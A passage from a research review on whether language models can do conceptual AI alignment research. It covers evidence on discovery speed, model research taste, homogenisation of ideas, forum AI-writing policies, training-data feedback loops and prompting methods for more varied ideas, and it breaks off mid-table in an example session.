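However, easy checking cannot be the whole explanation. *How much has discovery accelerated?* compared the pace of public discoveries in several fields, mostly using data up to August 2026. Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen steeply, and those for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. Mathematics had probably sped up as well. But seven measures of algorithmic progress showed no clear acceleration, although most of them can be scored automatically. The chess program Stockfish kept improving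 at its usual rate, and its developers credited a language model with just one small change. Laboratories may be keeping some algorithmic discoveries secret. If they are not, fields must also differ in how much people spend on them or how hard their problems are for models.

### Can models tell a good proposal from a bad one?

When an idea can't be tested, researchers rely on judgement, often called research taste. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge proposals for empirical AI safety research. This is the closest available evidence on conceptual work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, using questions reconstructed from 93 human proposals and others that the team added. Experienced safety researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

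Even experts often disagreed. Before the discussions, their preferences matched other researchers' only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 68% for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after the discussions. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that researchers agree on these pairs 77% of the time.

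The best model, Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of pairs. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both leading models on general tasks, scored near chance. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 only just beat guessing and the ranking of the models is unreliable.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. This implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right, where both proposals answered the same question. Guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two answers to one question give too much weight to how closely each answers it. If so, the models have a consistent bias, which should be easier to correct than a general lack of judgement.

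TASTE measures agreement with experienced researchers, who may prefer proposals that fit the literature they know. Keeping only confident, clear-cut preferences makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes the unusual proposals that divide experts. For example, if mathematicians in early 2026 had been asked to choose between a plan to prove the unit distance conjecture and a plan to refute it with number systems of growing degree, most would probably have chosen the first. Gowers writes that it had never occurred to him to try to disprove it. A model trained to match their choices would have learned to reject the approach that worked.

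Those mathematicians would have been reasonable, since most long shots fail. But a model can try the long shot anyway, and if it finds a proof, the result stands whatever experts thought of the approach. Conceptual research has no comparable check. If a developer trained a model on alignment researchers' preferences and used it to filter ideas, the filter might remove a lot of nonsense, but it would also remove some extensions, and nobody would find out which. One way to test for this would be to have such a model rank old proposals that experts disliked at the time, including some they later came to value and some they were right to dislike.

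### Has anyone tried hard enough?

A rival explanation is that people have put enormous effort into mathematics and very little into conceptual alignment research. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, observes that the best autonomous results have come from running models on entire lists of problems, some of which they solve. Bloom's website of Erdős problems supplied such a list, with 652 still open when Quanta Magazine described it. A Google DeepMind agent attempted 353 of them and solved nine, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Alignment theorists, by contrast, have mostly reported on a few people's everyday use of chatbots.

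A problem can remain unsolved simply because it hasn't received enough attention. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from its then unreleased model Astra. Within a day, Alpöge reported that Fable had solved five of the same problems from a generic prompt, without internet access. Fable could apparently have solved them earlier if anyone had asked. Wood makes the same point about human experts and the unit distance problem. Present models may likewise be able to answer some conceptual questions about alignment that nobody has yet put to them in the right form.

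But the difference in effort is partly a result of the difference in checking. DeepMind's agent failed on 344 of 353 problems, but because the team had chosen problems already written in formal logic, those failures used computing time and little of anybody's attention. If the problems had been conceptual questions, experts would have had to read all 353 answers. It is also easier to tell whether an answer is new when the question is precise. When two amateurs announced on Christmas Day 2025 that a model had solved Erdős problem 333, another user pointed out within hours that Erdős had settled it in 1977.

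Making the list also took conceptual work, because Erdős stated some problems ambiguously and Bloom had to decide which version made the most sense. Nobody has done this for alignment theory on a similar scale. Where theorists have stated exact conjectures, as with natural latents, models have helped to settle them. That fits both explanations, because an exact conjecture attracts effort and makes checking possible.

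A large, well-funded attempt to answer conceptual questions could show whether the gap comes from too little effort or from the difficulty of checking answers. If the cause is too little effort, independent experts who don't know where the answers came from should agree that some of them are extensions. If the cause is the difficulty of checking, the attempt should produce many plausible answers but little agreement about which are good. The second outcome is more likely given the low agreement among researchers in TASTE before discussion and filtering, even though the questions there were empirical. Too little effort probably explains part of the gap, but with more effort, checking would become the obstacle fairly soon.

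### Is good recombination enough?

Some people doubt that extension is the right goal. Willison (2024) quotes the programmer Jon Udell, who expected no genuinely novel ideas from language models but argued that most creative acts "entail novel recombinations of known ideas and methods". The unit distance proof supports part of this. In the MAA's account, the model worked with known ideas, and its contribution was to assume that Erdős was wrong and keep trying. Bloom likewise credits patience combined with knowledge of a vast range of techniques. If joining old ideas can settle a famous problem after 80 years, a model's tendency to connect existing work looks less like a defect.

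Alignment theory could gain from this too. Its problems overlap with those in economics, law, biology and computer security, and few theorists know all of these fields well. If a model found that auditors had already solved a version of an oversight problem, it would save researchers years of work, even if it added no new concept.

But recombination is safer in mathematics than in conceptual work. If two theorems are true and each step that joins them is valid, the conclusion is true. Conceptual arguments often depend on unstated assumptions, and the assumptions behind one argument may not fit another. The invented proposal for surprise retraining, for example, looked sound until a short calculation showed that deception could still be advantageous. The risk of such errors also grows with the length of the argument. If an argument has ten steps and each has an independent 90% chance of holding,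 the chance that all ten hold is only about 35%.

Udell's defence therefore works best where someone can test the combination. The calculation about retraining was possible because Hubinger and colleagues had supplied a toy example with exact payoffs. When a conceptual proposal has no such example, building one may be more useful than proposing another combination, because it lets people find out when a plausible combination fails.

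## Does relying on models narrow what researchers explore?

A model that recombines ideas well could still harm a field if it gives everyone the same combinations. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, writers who received ideas from a language model wrote more creative short stories than writers who didn't, but their stories were also more similar to one another.

Models could narrow research in three ways. One person may consider fewer ideas, different people may converge on the same ideas, or a whole field may cover fewer topics. One of these can happen without the others. For example, if a hundred people each study a different topic, and using a model leads them all to study the same ten, each person covers more topics but the group covers fewer. The evidence on all three comes from creative tasks and research in general, not from conceptual alignment research.

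### One person's range

The evidence on individual scientists suggests that they are exploring a wider range of fields. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tracks the publications of 775,323 mostly biomedical scientists. The average number of fields these scientists published in rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, which is 15.6% more than the earlier trend would predict. The share publishing in a field new to them rose from 30.4% to 35.5% over the same period.

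Zheng and colleagues used the wording of papers to estimate how heavily each scientist relied on AI for writing. The heavy users already worked in more fields than other scientists before 2023, and the gap then widened. Language models may not have caused the difference, because adventurous scientists may have adopted the tools sooner.

Researchers may also publish in more fields without considering more ideas about any one problem. A theorist might use a model to move into economics and then accept the first answer it gives about incentives. To detect that, someone would have to record every idea that researchers consider before they choose one, with and without a model. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) comes a little closer to this with a group game, in which people made more unique guesses when AI agents were present. But the agents were fellow players, and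 a model that someone consults before starting to think may have a different effect.

### Different people, similar ideas

The best experiment on convergence distinguishes between taking ideas from a model and using it only to help explain one's own, which people often conflate. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. One group worked without AI. A second received a metaphor and a short explanation of it from a model. A third invented their own metaphors and had the model's help only with the explanations.

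Dong and Yakura measured how close each metaphor's embedding was to the average of the others on the same topic. A higher number means less variety.

| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests the metaphor | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helps only with the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

AI suggestions reduced diversity, measured as one minus this similarity, by about 6% among native speakers and 9% among non-native speakers. When people supplied the metaphors, the loss was too small to distinguish from chance. Non-native speakers were more varied than native speakers without AI, and AI suggestions seemed to erase most of that advantage, though the difference between the two groups' losses was not statistically significant.

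When Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the embeddings, however, the texts converged in both AI conditions. Help with expression made the writing more alike but left the ideas varied. Anyone measuring narrowing from published text could therefore mistake similar prose for similar ideas.

Individual writers still have a reason to take the suggestions, because independent raters who did not know which writers had used AI gave higher creativity scores when AI had supplied the ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off for product ideas. GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely as people's to rank in the top 10% for customers' willingness to buy, but they were more alike. The researchers found the same lack of diversity when they reanalysed data from three earlier studies, although newer models came closer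 to matching the diversity of people's ideas.

Writing a metaphor takes minutes and requires no expertise. An alignment theorist may work on one problem for months and have firm opinions about which approaches are hopeless, so they would probably follow a model's first suggestion less often than someone writing a metaphor. Theorists who all read the same forums may also have converged on similar ideas before using a model, which would leave less variety for it to remove.

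### Fewer topics across a field

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* later accepted, covers 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published from 1980 to 2025. Hao and colleagues used a language model to identify 310,957 papers (0.75%) that rely on AI methods. They then drew batches of AI papers and of other papers and measured how much of the embedding space each batch covered.

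The AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and the range was narrower in all six sciences and in over 70% of more than 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with each other, which suggests that researchers were concentrating on popular results without building on one another's work. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not.

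The 4.63% figure compares the range of topics in papers that used AI with the range in papers that didn't, though people often repeat it as the share of topics that science has lost. The AI papers make up 0.75% of the total, so they could hardly have narrowed science as a whole by that much. Most of the AI they used was older machine learning, such as programs that classify images. Hao and colleagues found that AI work was concentrated in areas with plentiful data, and they acknowledge that they could not establish cause and effect.

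The evidence that research has narrowed since ChatGPT is weak. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much randomly paired papers differed in their words and technical terms, using 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025. The diversity of physics and mathematics papers did not change over that period. Computer science papers grew more alike at an almost constant rate, starting well before 2022, as the field gathered around deep learning. This trend slowed slightly after 2021.

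Most of the apparent acceleration in convergence among health and life sciences papers after 2022 disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 stock phrases about licensing, authors' contributions and similar matters. In a simple before-and-after comparison, this change in publishers' templates would have looked like an effect of language models. Zheng and colleagues found that papers in major fields spread more evenly over some 3,000 topics after 2022.

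AI use is also associated with novelty in individual papers. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) scored the creativity of over a million papers by combining novelty with citations. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to score in the top tenth. Those that applied existing AI as a tool did best at combining old knowledge in new ways, while those that adapted AI to a problem did relatively better at introducing new phrases. These strengths roughly correspond to recombination and extension, though a new phrase may not express a new concept. Most of the papers predate chatbots, and papers that are individually novel can still cluster around one topic.

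### What a small field could lose

A small field has fewer people who might come up with a neglected idea. Suppose each researcher has a 5% chance of thinking of a particular approach. In a field of 40 people who think independently, the chance that at least one of them thinks of it is 87%. If half of them take their ideas from a model that never suggests this approach, the chance falls to 64%. In a field of 4,000, somebody would almost certainly think of it either way.

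The calculation leaves out what a model might add from fields such as economics or law, which few theorists know well. Exploration narrows when many researchers ask models about the same question and accept similar answers, which is likely if models from different companies also resemble each other.

A field cannot easily restore the lost diversity by simulating more colleagues. Dong and Yakura gave three models personas based on their participants' real ages, education, languages and other traits. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached only 75% of the diversity of the people who wrote without AI. Prompts in the participants' native languages and higher temperatures helped, but in the only setting that was clearly more diverse than the rest, about one word in seven was gibberish.

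The mechanism in Hao and colleagues' study applies poorly to conceptual alignment research, which has little data for researchers to gather around. But agents already do well on alignment problems with a measurable score, so researchers who want their help have a reason to choose those problems over conceptual ones. The field could then produce more empirical and less conceptual work, even if the ideas within each remained as varied as before. Nobody appears to have measured whether this is happening.

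### How narrow was alignment research before chatbots?

If alignment research looks narrow today, language models may not be the cause. In 2021, before chatbots were widely used, the Alignment Forum already had a small circle of approved members and a short standard reading list. In a 2024 study of how the field produces and judges knowledge, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that AI safety rests on overlapping communities whose forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions reinforce one another.

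Co-authorship shows a similar separation. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from machine-learning conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within one community, and about 5% of papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two communities. These figures cover papers from both before and after ChatGPT's release, so they don't show whether the separation was growing or shrinking.

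Jonas Hallgren, who writes on LessWrong, complained that posts about automating alignment research focus on how one person could verify one claim and never cite metascience, the study of how science works. Engineers know how to build networks that stay reliable when some of their members fail, and Hallgren wanted the same kind of thinking about how a community checks results. One reader replied that LessWrong's tradition centres on individual excellence, so such proposals feel unnatural there. Another commenter suspected that much of the discussion was not entirely serious, because automated alignment research gives AI companies a convenient answer when they have no better plan.

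This gap came from people's reading habits, though a few complaints are not enough to show how insular a field is. A model could even help close the gap, since it was probably trained on far more metascience than most forum users have read.

Researchers could establish a baseline by sorting alignment posts from 2018 onwards by the ideas in them and measuring how diverse those ideas were each year. They would have to account for the rise of chatbots. Once chatbots became the most important AI systems, alignment researchers had good reason to write about them, so posts would have converged on that topic even if no author had ever used one. It would also help to compare authors who get ideas from models with authors who don't, but only with data on how varied each group's work was beforehand. Without that data, the comparison would have the same problem as the one between heavy and light users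 of AI writing in biomedicine.

### LessWrong's rules on model writing

LessWrong adopted a policy on model writing in March 2025, after a rise in posts and comments that looked model-written. First-time authors could not submit any AI text. Established users had to add significant value, vouch for everything in the post and spend at least one minute per 50 words, or about 26 minutes for a post of average length. They also had to avoid the typical AI assistant style. The moderators later admitted that this last condition amounted to a ban, which they enforced fairly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else.

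LessWrong's 2026 update replaced this with a requirement that authors put model output in a marked block that names the model. The rule covers text that a model wrote and a person edited, or that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. Light editing is exempt. The site automatically rejects posts whose unlabelled text scores too high on an AI detector, and it now treats established and new users the same.

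The moderators' main reason is that readers take a post as testimony about what its author believes. A reader who asks why the author is so confident about a claim gains nothing from learning that a model wrote the sentence and the author isn't very confident. Another moderator cared more about the implied promise that every statement is worth reading.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, said he dictates rough drafts, has a model turn them into prose in his style and then edits the result. He objected that, as he read the rules, he would have had to label several popular posts as model output, which he thought readers would take as a sign of poor quality. The moderators replied that the posts he listed were fine and that none would have triggered the detector. A second user defended the same method, then reported that the cleaned-up transcripts were basically useless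 and that he was rewriting everything by hand. In *A letter to the editor*, a newcomer complains that detectors flag people who naturally write in a structured way and use many dashes.

Someone interested in automated alignment research argued that people have less reason to spend weeks on good research done with a model if it gets the same label as careless text. A moderator answered that current models could not do useful alignment research without an expert to check it, and that the expert could write up the work or vouch for it.

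The part of LessWrong's policy that matters most for idea diversity is that authors need not label facts, arguments or examples they developed with a model's help, as long as they write the text themselves. When a user worried that even a term suggested by a model would need a label, a moderator explained that the rule concerned whole phrases and added, "Please talk to LLMs a bunch when writing things." In Dong and Yakura's experiment, however, variety fell when a model supplied the ideas, which the policy exempts, and survived when it only helped to express them, which the policy labels. The exemption is reasonable for a policy about testimony, and a detector could not recognise a borrowed idea anyway, but the labels can't be expected to show whether models are narrowing the discussion.

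### The EA Forum's labels

The EA Forum, a separate site with its own moderators, first asked authors to disclose AI writing. Some who had used AI only for research, or not at all, added needless disclosures. Others posted low-effort AI text with a note saying they had substantially edited and endorsed it. On 3 July 2026, the moderators switched to automatic labels based on scores from Pangram, a commercial AI detector they had found remarkably accurate. Posts can now be labeled as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text would go unlabeled, and authors can dispute the result.

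They call this a "liberal" option. A ban would hurt writers who find models helpful for expressing their ideas. Relying on votes alone would waste readers' time, because some generated posts look good until readers look closely and find only a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, padded with repetition.

Users disagree about what a label should indicate. One commenter argued that someone who repeats a model's bad reasoning in their own words does more harm than someone who uses a model to express ideas they have checked. Another wanted to know whose words he was reading regardless of the quality of the ideas, partly because he finds AI writing "samey and boring".

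Labels have not satisfied everyone. In *Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed*, a daily reader complains that most of the long, complicated posts from new accounts turn out to be entirely AI-generated. The reader wants to give newcomers a chance but says AI posts drown them out. A commenter who works more than 60 hours a week replies that they often have to choose between developing an idea with a chatbot and not posting it. The head of the team that runs the site cites a good post that two authors dictated to a model, and doubts that any simple rule could separate such posts from the rest.

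The complaint about newcomers suggests another way a field could narrow. If readers learn that long posts by unknown authors are probably model-generated, they may stop opening them, and new ideas from outsiders will be less likely to be noticed. The range of ideas on the forum would then shrink even if established researchers never took ideas from models.

### How many posts do models write?

Neither forum seems to have published the share of its posts that models write. In 2025, a LessWrong moderator was "quite confident" that many new submissions were AI-generated and said that such submissions had become much harder to recognise. Another user counted 507 accepted posts in February 2026 and about a dozen manual rejections for AI writing over six months. These counts are little help in estimating the total, because an automated detector made most of the rejections and nobody knows how many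 AI-written posts it missed.

There are better figures for the web as a whole. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) ran an open version of the AI-text detector Pangram on English-language pages from Common Crawl. In a sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship, and the share was over a third among pages published since ChatGPT's release. The detector flagged only about 1% of pages on .com sites in January 2021, when hardly any AI text existed, so false alarms explain little of the rise. In January 2026, the rate was about 9% on .com sites and 1% on .edu sites, so nobody can infer the forums' share from the average.

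AI-generated forum posts would be easy to count directly. *The rising tide pt1* (2026) used Pangram to estimate the share of fully AI-generated abstracts in quantum physics from October 2022 to April 2026. The EA Forum already scans its own posts, and anyone could run a detector on a public copy of LessWrong. But the count would cover only wording, so it would miss every idea that an author took from a model and wrote up by hand.

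### When model writing becomes training data

Many developers train on Common Crawl, so text that models write today can end up in the training data of later ones. In alignment, a model trained on forum posts might suggest a standard idea, which a researcher then posts. The idea would appear more often in the next model's training data, and that model would suggest it more readily. Because the alignment literature is small, a few hundred posts could make a difference.

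The effect of such a loop depends on how much of the text people still write themselves. Suppose half of what people write about a question gives the standard answer, and each model quadruples the odds of that answer relative to its training text. The first model then gives it 80% of the time. If models write 10% of the text that the next model learns from, the standard answer's share of that text rises from 50% to 53% and stays there. If models write half the text, the share rises to 65% in the first round and levels off at 70%. The standard answer takes over completely only if models write all the text.

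The example assumes each model learns from new text alone. Real training data also includes years of older human writing, which would weaken the loop. The example also assumes people are unaffected by what models tell them. If researchers adopt the standard answer after hearing it from a chatbot, the human half of the text shifts too, which strengthens the loop.

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lose the rare parts of the original text first. This would harm the development of ideas, since an extension is rare when it first appears. More recent evidence is thin. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) suggests that feedback between models and their training may reduce diversity, and cites Murthy and colleagues in support. But Murthy and colleagues compared models with people without training any model on another's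 output, so their study cannot show that such feedback caused the lower diversity they found in models.

Forum policies could weaken the loop a little. LessWrong's blocks record the model's name in the page's code, so a developer could filter them out before training. *LLM acceptable use policy* proposes requiring people to improve AI-written text before posting it, unless they present it as a sample of model output. If people select and correct what they post, later models learn partly from human judgement. Neither measure affects a standard idea that someone has rewritten in their own words.

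Nobody appears to have measured any step of this loop for alignment writing, including how many posts contain ideas from models, how many of those posts reach training data, and whether successive models give less varied answers to conceptual questions. The last would be the easiest to measure, by putting the same fifty questions to every new model in a family, without web search, and sorting the answers by idea. If the answers became less varied, post-training could still be the cause. To isolate the loop, researchers would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in whether their training data includes forum posts written with AI, and they would need a reliable record of which posts those were.

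## What helps a model or its user get beyond the canon?

People who want less familiar answers can change the prompt, search through more answers, or train the model differently. Nobody appears to have tested any of these methods on conceptual alignment research. The evidence comes from product design, machine learning and science in general, and most of it measures how varied ideas are or how novel they seem. Ideas can be varied and seem novel without extending earlier work.

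### Changing the prompt

The simplest change is to describe a problem without forum terms. Kargupta, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *Sparking Scientific Creativity via LLM-Driven Interdisciplinary Inspiration*, built this step into a system called IDEA-CATALYST, which works as follows:

1. It splits a problem into questions and writes each one both in the field's terms and without jargon. A question about when an AI system should take the initiative became "When should control be exercised versus withheld?"
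2. It picks distant fields that may have faced the plain question and searches their papers using their own vocabulary.
3. It drops any field in which most of the papers it finds are irrelevant.
4. It translates what is left back into the original problem and ranks the resulting ideas.

The researchers took 400 problems from published interdisciplinary papers. A model judge then compared each system's top idea with the idea in the paper. The table shows how often the judge preferred the system's idea.

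| System | More novel | More useful |
|---|---|---|
| Model chooses any outside field | 13.5% | 35.5% |
| Model reads the home field, then must choose a distant one | 68.0% | 70.3% |
| IDEA-CATALYST | 83.3% | 65.8% |

A model judge probably favours model-written ideas, so these figures do not show that IDEA-CATALYST beats published research. The differences between the systems are more informative. When the model could choose any field, it chose computer science 947 times in at most 1,200 ideas, so users should rule out neighbouring fields explicitly. IDEA-CATALYST scored higher than the second system on novelty, but its top idea scored somewhat lower on usefulness. Kargupta and colleagues did not test the plain-language step separately, so its contribution is unknown.

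Users can also supply material from another discipline, but this can make the ideas less novel. In *More Than Can Be Said* (2026), inspiration from an unrelated field lowered the novelty score of an ordinary prompted model from 3.89 to 3.45. It raised the score of a more structured system from 4.17 to 4.33, apparently because that system extracted the underlying structure of the material. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) also cites evidence that better retrieval often makes answers less varied, because models stick closely to the passages they are given.

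Ideas borrowed from other fields often add nothing. In one of Kargupta and colleagues' examples, the simpler system borrowed "theory of mind" from psychology, but its conclusion, that an AI with this ability would better predict what users want, mostly restated the goal. IDEA-CATALYST instead found a mechanism: partners who keep exchanging information can switch between leading and following as a task changes. A user could ask for a mechanism before asking how to apply it.

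A third change is to ban standard answers by name. Shahhosseini and colleagues describe a version for programming, denial prompting, in which each round forbids a technique the model just used. For an alignment question, the user would list the ideas in a few default answers and ask again with those ideas excluded. A general request for originality has a smaller effect. In a creativity test the survey cites, instructions raised novelty from 3.78 to 4.05, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference.

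It is easier to check whether a model has avoided a list of banned ideas than whether it has been original, but the model may return a banned idea under another name. Forum vocabulary in the list could also pull answers towards the forums, so plain words are better. The standard answer may also be right, in which case banning it leads to a worse answer.

Users can also have the model answer as different people. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o for ten fitness products each. They sorted the ideas by industry, customer need and type of product. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations of these categories, and the model's covered 89. The model's total rose to 164 when each session was given the persona of a famous fitness entrepreneur. It rose to 208 when each was given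 a randomly chosen ordinary persona, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for libraries.

Giving the model a persona also made its ideas within a session more alike. To counter this, Deng and colleagues had the model write short titles, revise them to be more different and only then expand them. With both personas and this revision step, the model's ideas were more varied than people's. In Dong and Yakura's test, personas did not make the model's output as varied as people's, but that test used metaphors, a different measure and no revision step. Without personas, ideas from separate sessions may be becoming more alike as models change. The first ideas from ten sessions covered 8.7 categories on average with GPT-4o and 4.2 with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 14.3 for ten people.

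### Searching through many answers

A user can also sample many answers to the same prompt, group those that make the same claim for the same reason, keep one from each group and develop the best. Grouping by embedding alone is risky because two different ideas can score as more similar than two versions of the same idea. Deng and colleagues found a similarity of 0.71 between a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, but only 0.37 between two people's suggestions to eat more fruit.

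Picking the best ideas from a large pool is not enough. In *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026), generating ideas and reranking them produced no strong ideas that weren't duplicates. Refining every idea worked better, but it took a lot of resources and left more duplicates than refining a varied subset. Varied ideas also have to suit the researcher. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) found that four of 24 researchers got directions that repeated someone else's, and that maximizing variety alone gave people directions that did not fit their work.

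Verbalized sampling is an easier way to get variety. The user asks for several answers in one response, each with a probability, and then draws one according to those probabilities (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The probabilities may add little. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers to simple questions when asked for a list of up to 100, and 87% when it also had to give probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%.

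A more ambitious search pairs distant concepts. In *LLM Daydreaming*, the essayist Gwern proposes a background process loosely modelled on the wandering human mind:

1. A program draws two random concepts from a store.
2. A model looks for a connection that is not obvious, such as a shared problem or a contradiction.
3. A critic model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Good results go into the store, where later pairs can use them.

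Gwern expects almost all pairs of concepts to be useless and guesses that the process could cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use, but the essay reports no experiment. The critic would be the weak point. A store of 500 concepts contains 124,750 pairs, so if one pair in 10,000 leads to a good idea, the store contains about 12 good ideas. A critic that accepts 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones would pass on about ten good ideas along with about 25,000 bad ones.

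Keeping one half of each pair fixed makes the search much smaller. The system in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) combined each participant's recent paper with 50 highly cited papers from other departments and 50 from the participant's own. An alignment researcher could likewise pair one open question with 500 concepts and read the results. But Gwern suspects that the most valuable connections may be those that seem least relevant to the user.

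The last search method is to reject any idea a judge finds familiar and let the model try again. Such a filter had mixed results in the automated alignment experiments, where methods the judge approved still had to perform well on benchmarks. Conceptual ideas would not have that second test, so the filter could let through strange ideas that support no conclusion. A safer rule would be to reject an idea only when the judge can quote an earlier text that contains it, and to ask of each remaining idea what someone would do differently if it were true.

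### Changing the training

Developers can reward variety directly by sampling several answers to each prompt and training the model to produce answers that score well on both quality and difference from one another. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses special tokens that each call for a different kind of answer. *PRISM* (2026) trains on sets of correct and varied solutions, and adds random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt so that the same prompt can lead to different solutions. It reports that this preserves diversity during later training in mathematics and programming.

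In those two fields, a program can remove wrong solutions before the model learns from them. Without such a check, training that rewards difference also rewards nonsense. Shahhosseini and colleagues report that earlier diversity training worked well for stories but often failed to carry over to science, where an idea also has to fit the evidence. Such training would probably be even harder to apply to conceptual alignment research.

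The alternative is to use a model with less post-training. Someone with access to a purely pretrained model could give it the opening of an essay on a problem and sample many continuations. This might avoid the narrowing that preference training causes, but it would probably produce more invalid answers, and it would lose whatever other post-training does to help a model reach new ideas. Most users also cannot retrain the strongest models.

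### Does more variety lead to better research?

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) is the largest experiment on whether varied ideas help AI research agents. It analysed 11,000 runs by agents on 75 machine-learning competitions, and measured variety as the entropy of the types of model that each agent planned to train in its first five ideas. Agents with more varied plans more often scored high enough that they would have won a medal against the human competitors. But these agents also ran on stronger language models, which could explain the correlation.

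A controlled test on 22 of the competitions avoided this problem by using one language model, DeepSeek R1, throughout. The researchers removed the instructions that encouraged variety and told some agents to propose similar ideas. The share of competitions in which an agent planned at most two types of model rose from 40% to 70%. The medal rate fell by 6.9 percentage points in one agent framework and 8.4 in another.

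In automated alignment research, by contrast, Chen and colleagues found that the diversity of ideas did not track performance. Several differences between the studies could explain this:

- **Failed attempts.** About half of the lost medals in the 2025 test came from two competitions in which agents kept trying to use a model called T5 and never got it working. More varied agents hit the same problem but had alternatives. The newer alignment agents could share working code, so they probably needed this insurance less.
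- **Timing.** Audran-Reiss and colleagues restricted the first five ideas, before the agents had any results. The alignment agents mostly narrowed their search after seeing scores, which can be a sensible response to evidence.
- **Direction of the change.** The 2025 test pushed variety below its usual level, while Chen and colleagues tried to raise it by giving agents different human ideas. Too little variety can hurt even if extra variety has no benefit.

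Varied starting points did help in Anthropic's earlier study of weak-to-strong supervision, but only when they were vague. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on that study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that a large pool of specific ideas written by Claude in advance worked much worse. The ideas were concentrated in a few directions, and many that sounded principled failed in practice. Variety therefore seems to help most when agents can test an idea early and abandon it.

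For conceptual work, the lack of a way to test ideas matters more than their lack of variety. Suppose each idea has a 30% chance of being right. Five versions of one idea are all right or all wrong, so the chance that at least one is right stays at 30%. With five independent ideas, that chance rises to 83%. But without a way to tell which ideas are right, a reader who picks one at random still has only a 30% chance of picking a right one.

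### The order of work between person and model

A person can judge ideas more independently if the model does not supply all of them. The following order of work is untested on conceptual alignment research, but related evidence supports parts of it:

1. The person writes down their own ideas, with reasons, before asking a model anything.
2. The model searches for earlier versions of each idea and for the strongest objections. It can then suggest ideas of its own.
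3. The person reads the earlier texts and decides what remains.

The main reason to write before asking a model is that people find it hard to ignore an example. Deng and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants borrowed from examples even after being told not to. *Doom Researching* (2026) argues that repeatedly questioning a model pulls a researcher's thinking towards the model's framing, though it offers no data of its own. Dong and Yakura's experiment with metaphors also supports letting people supply the ideas.

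Writing first does not guarantee originality, because a regular forum reader may write down the canon from memory. Deng and colleagues note that experts are especially prone to getting stuck on familiar solutions. Human ideas also did not improve results in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that didn't. The case for writing first is that it preserves variety between people, which a benchmark score for one team cannot measure.

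The person should make the final decision because a model's objections may miss the decisive flaw. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research on hard-to-supervise tasks could contain systematic errors that both people and agents overlook. A person making the decision could still miss these errors, but would have to understand the argument before relying on it.

### One session on one question

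In this invented session, a researcher asks when an AI system should defer to the person overseeing it. Before opening a chat, the researcher writes down two ideas: the system should ask before doing anything irreversible, and a supervisor who is rarely asked may get worse at answering.

The researcher first asks, "When should a corrigible AI defer to its overseer?" The model's default answer is that the AI should stay uncertain about what people want, defer when the stakes are high, and treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it is making a mistake. This answer restates existing ideas, including the argument about switching off, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed in 2016 as the "off-switch game".

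The changed prompt reads: "A worker is better than their supervisor at most of a job, but the supervisor has the final say. When should the worker ask before acting? Do not answer that the worker should ask when unsure, when a mistake would be permanent, or because an objection is evidence of a mistake. Use the attached passages about hospital alarms, airline pilots and cell membranes. For each, state the mechanism, then what it implies, then a case in which it would change what the worker does."

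The model returns three ideas, and the researcher has it search for earlier versions of each.

| Idea | Nearest earlier work | What remains |
|---|---|---|
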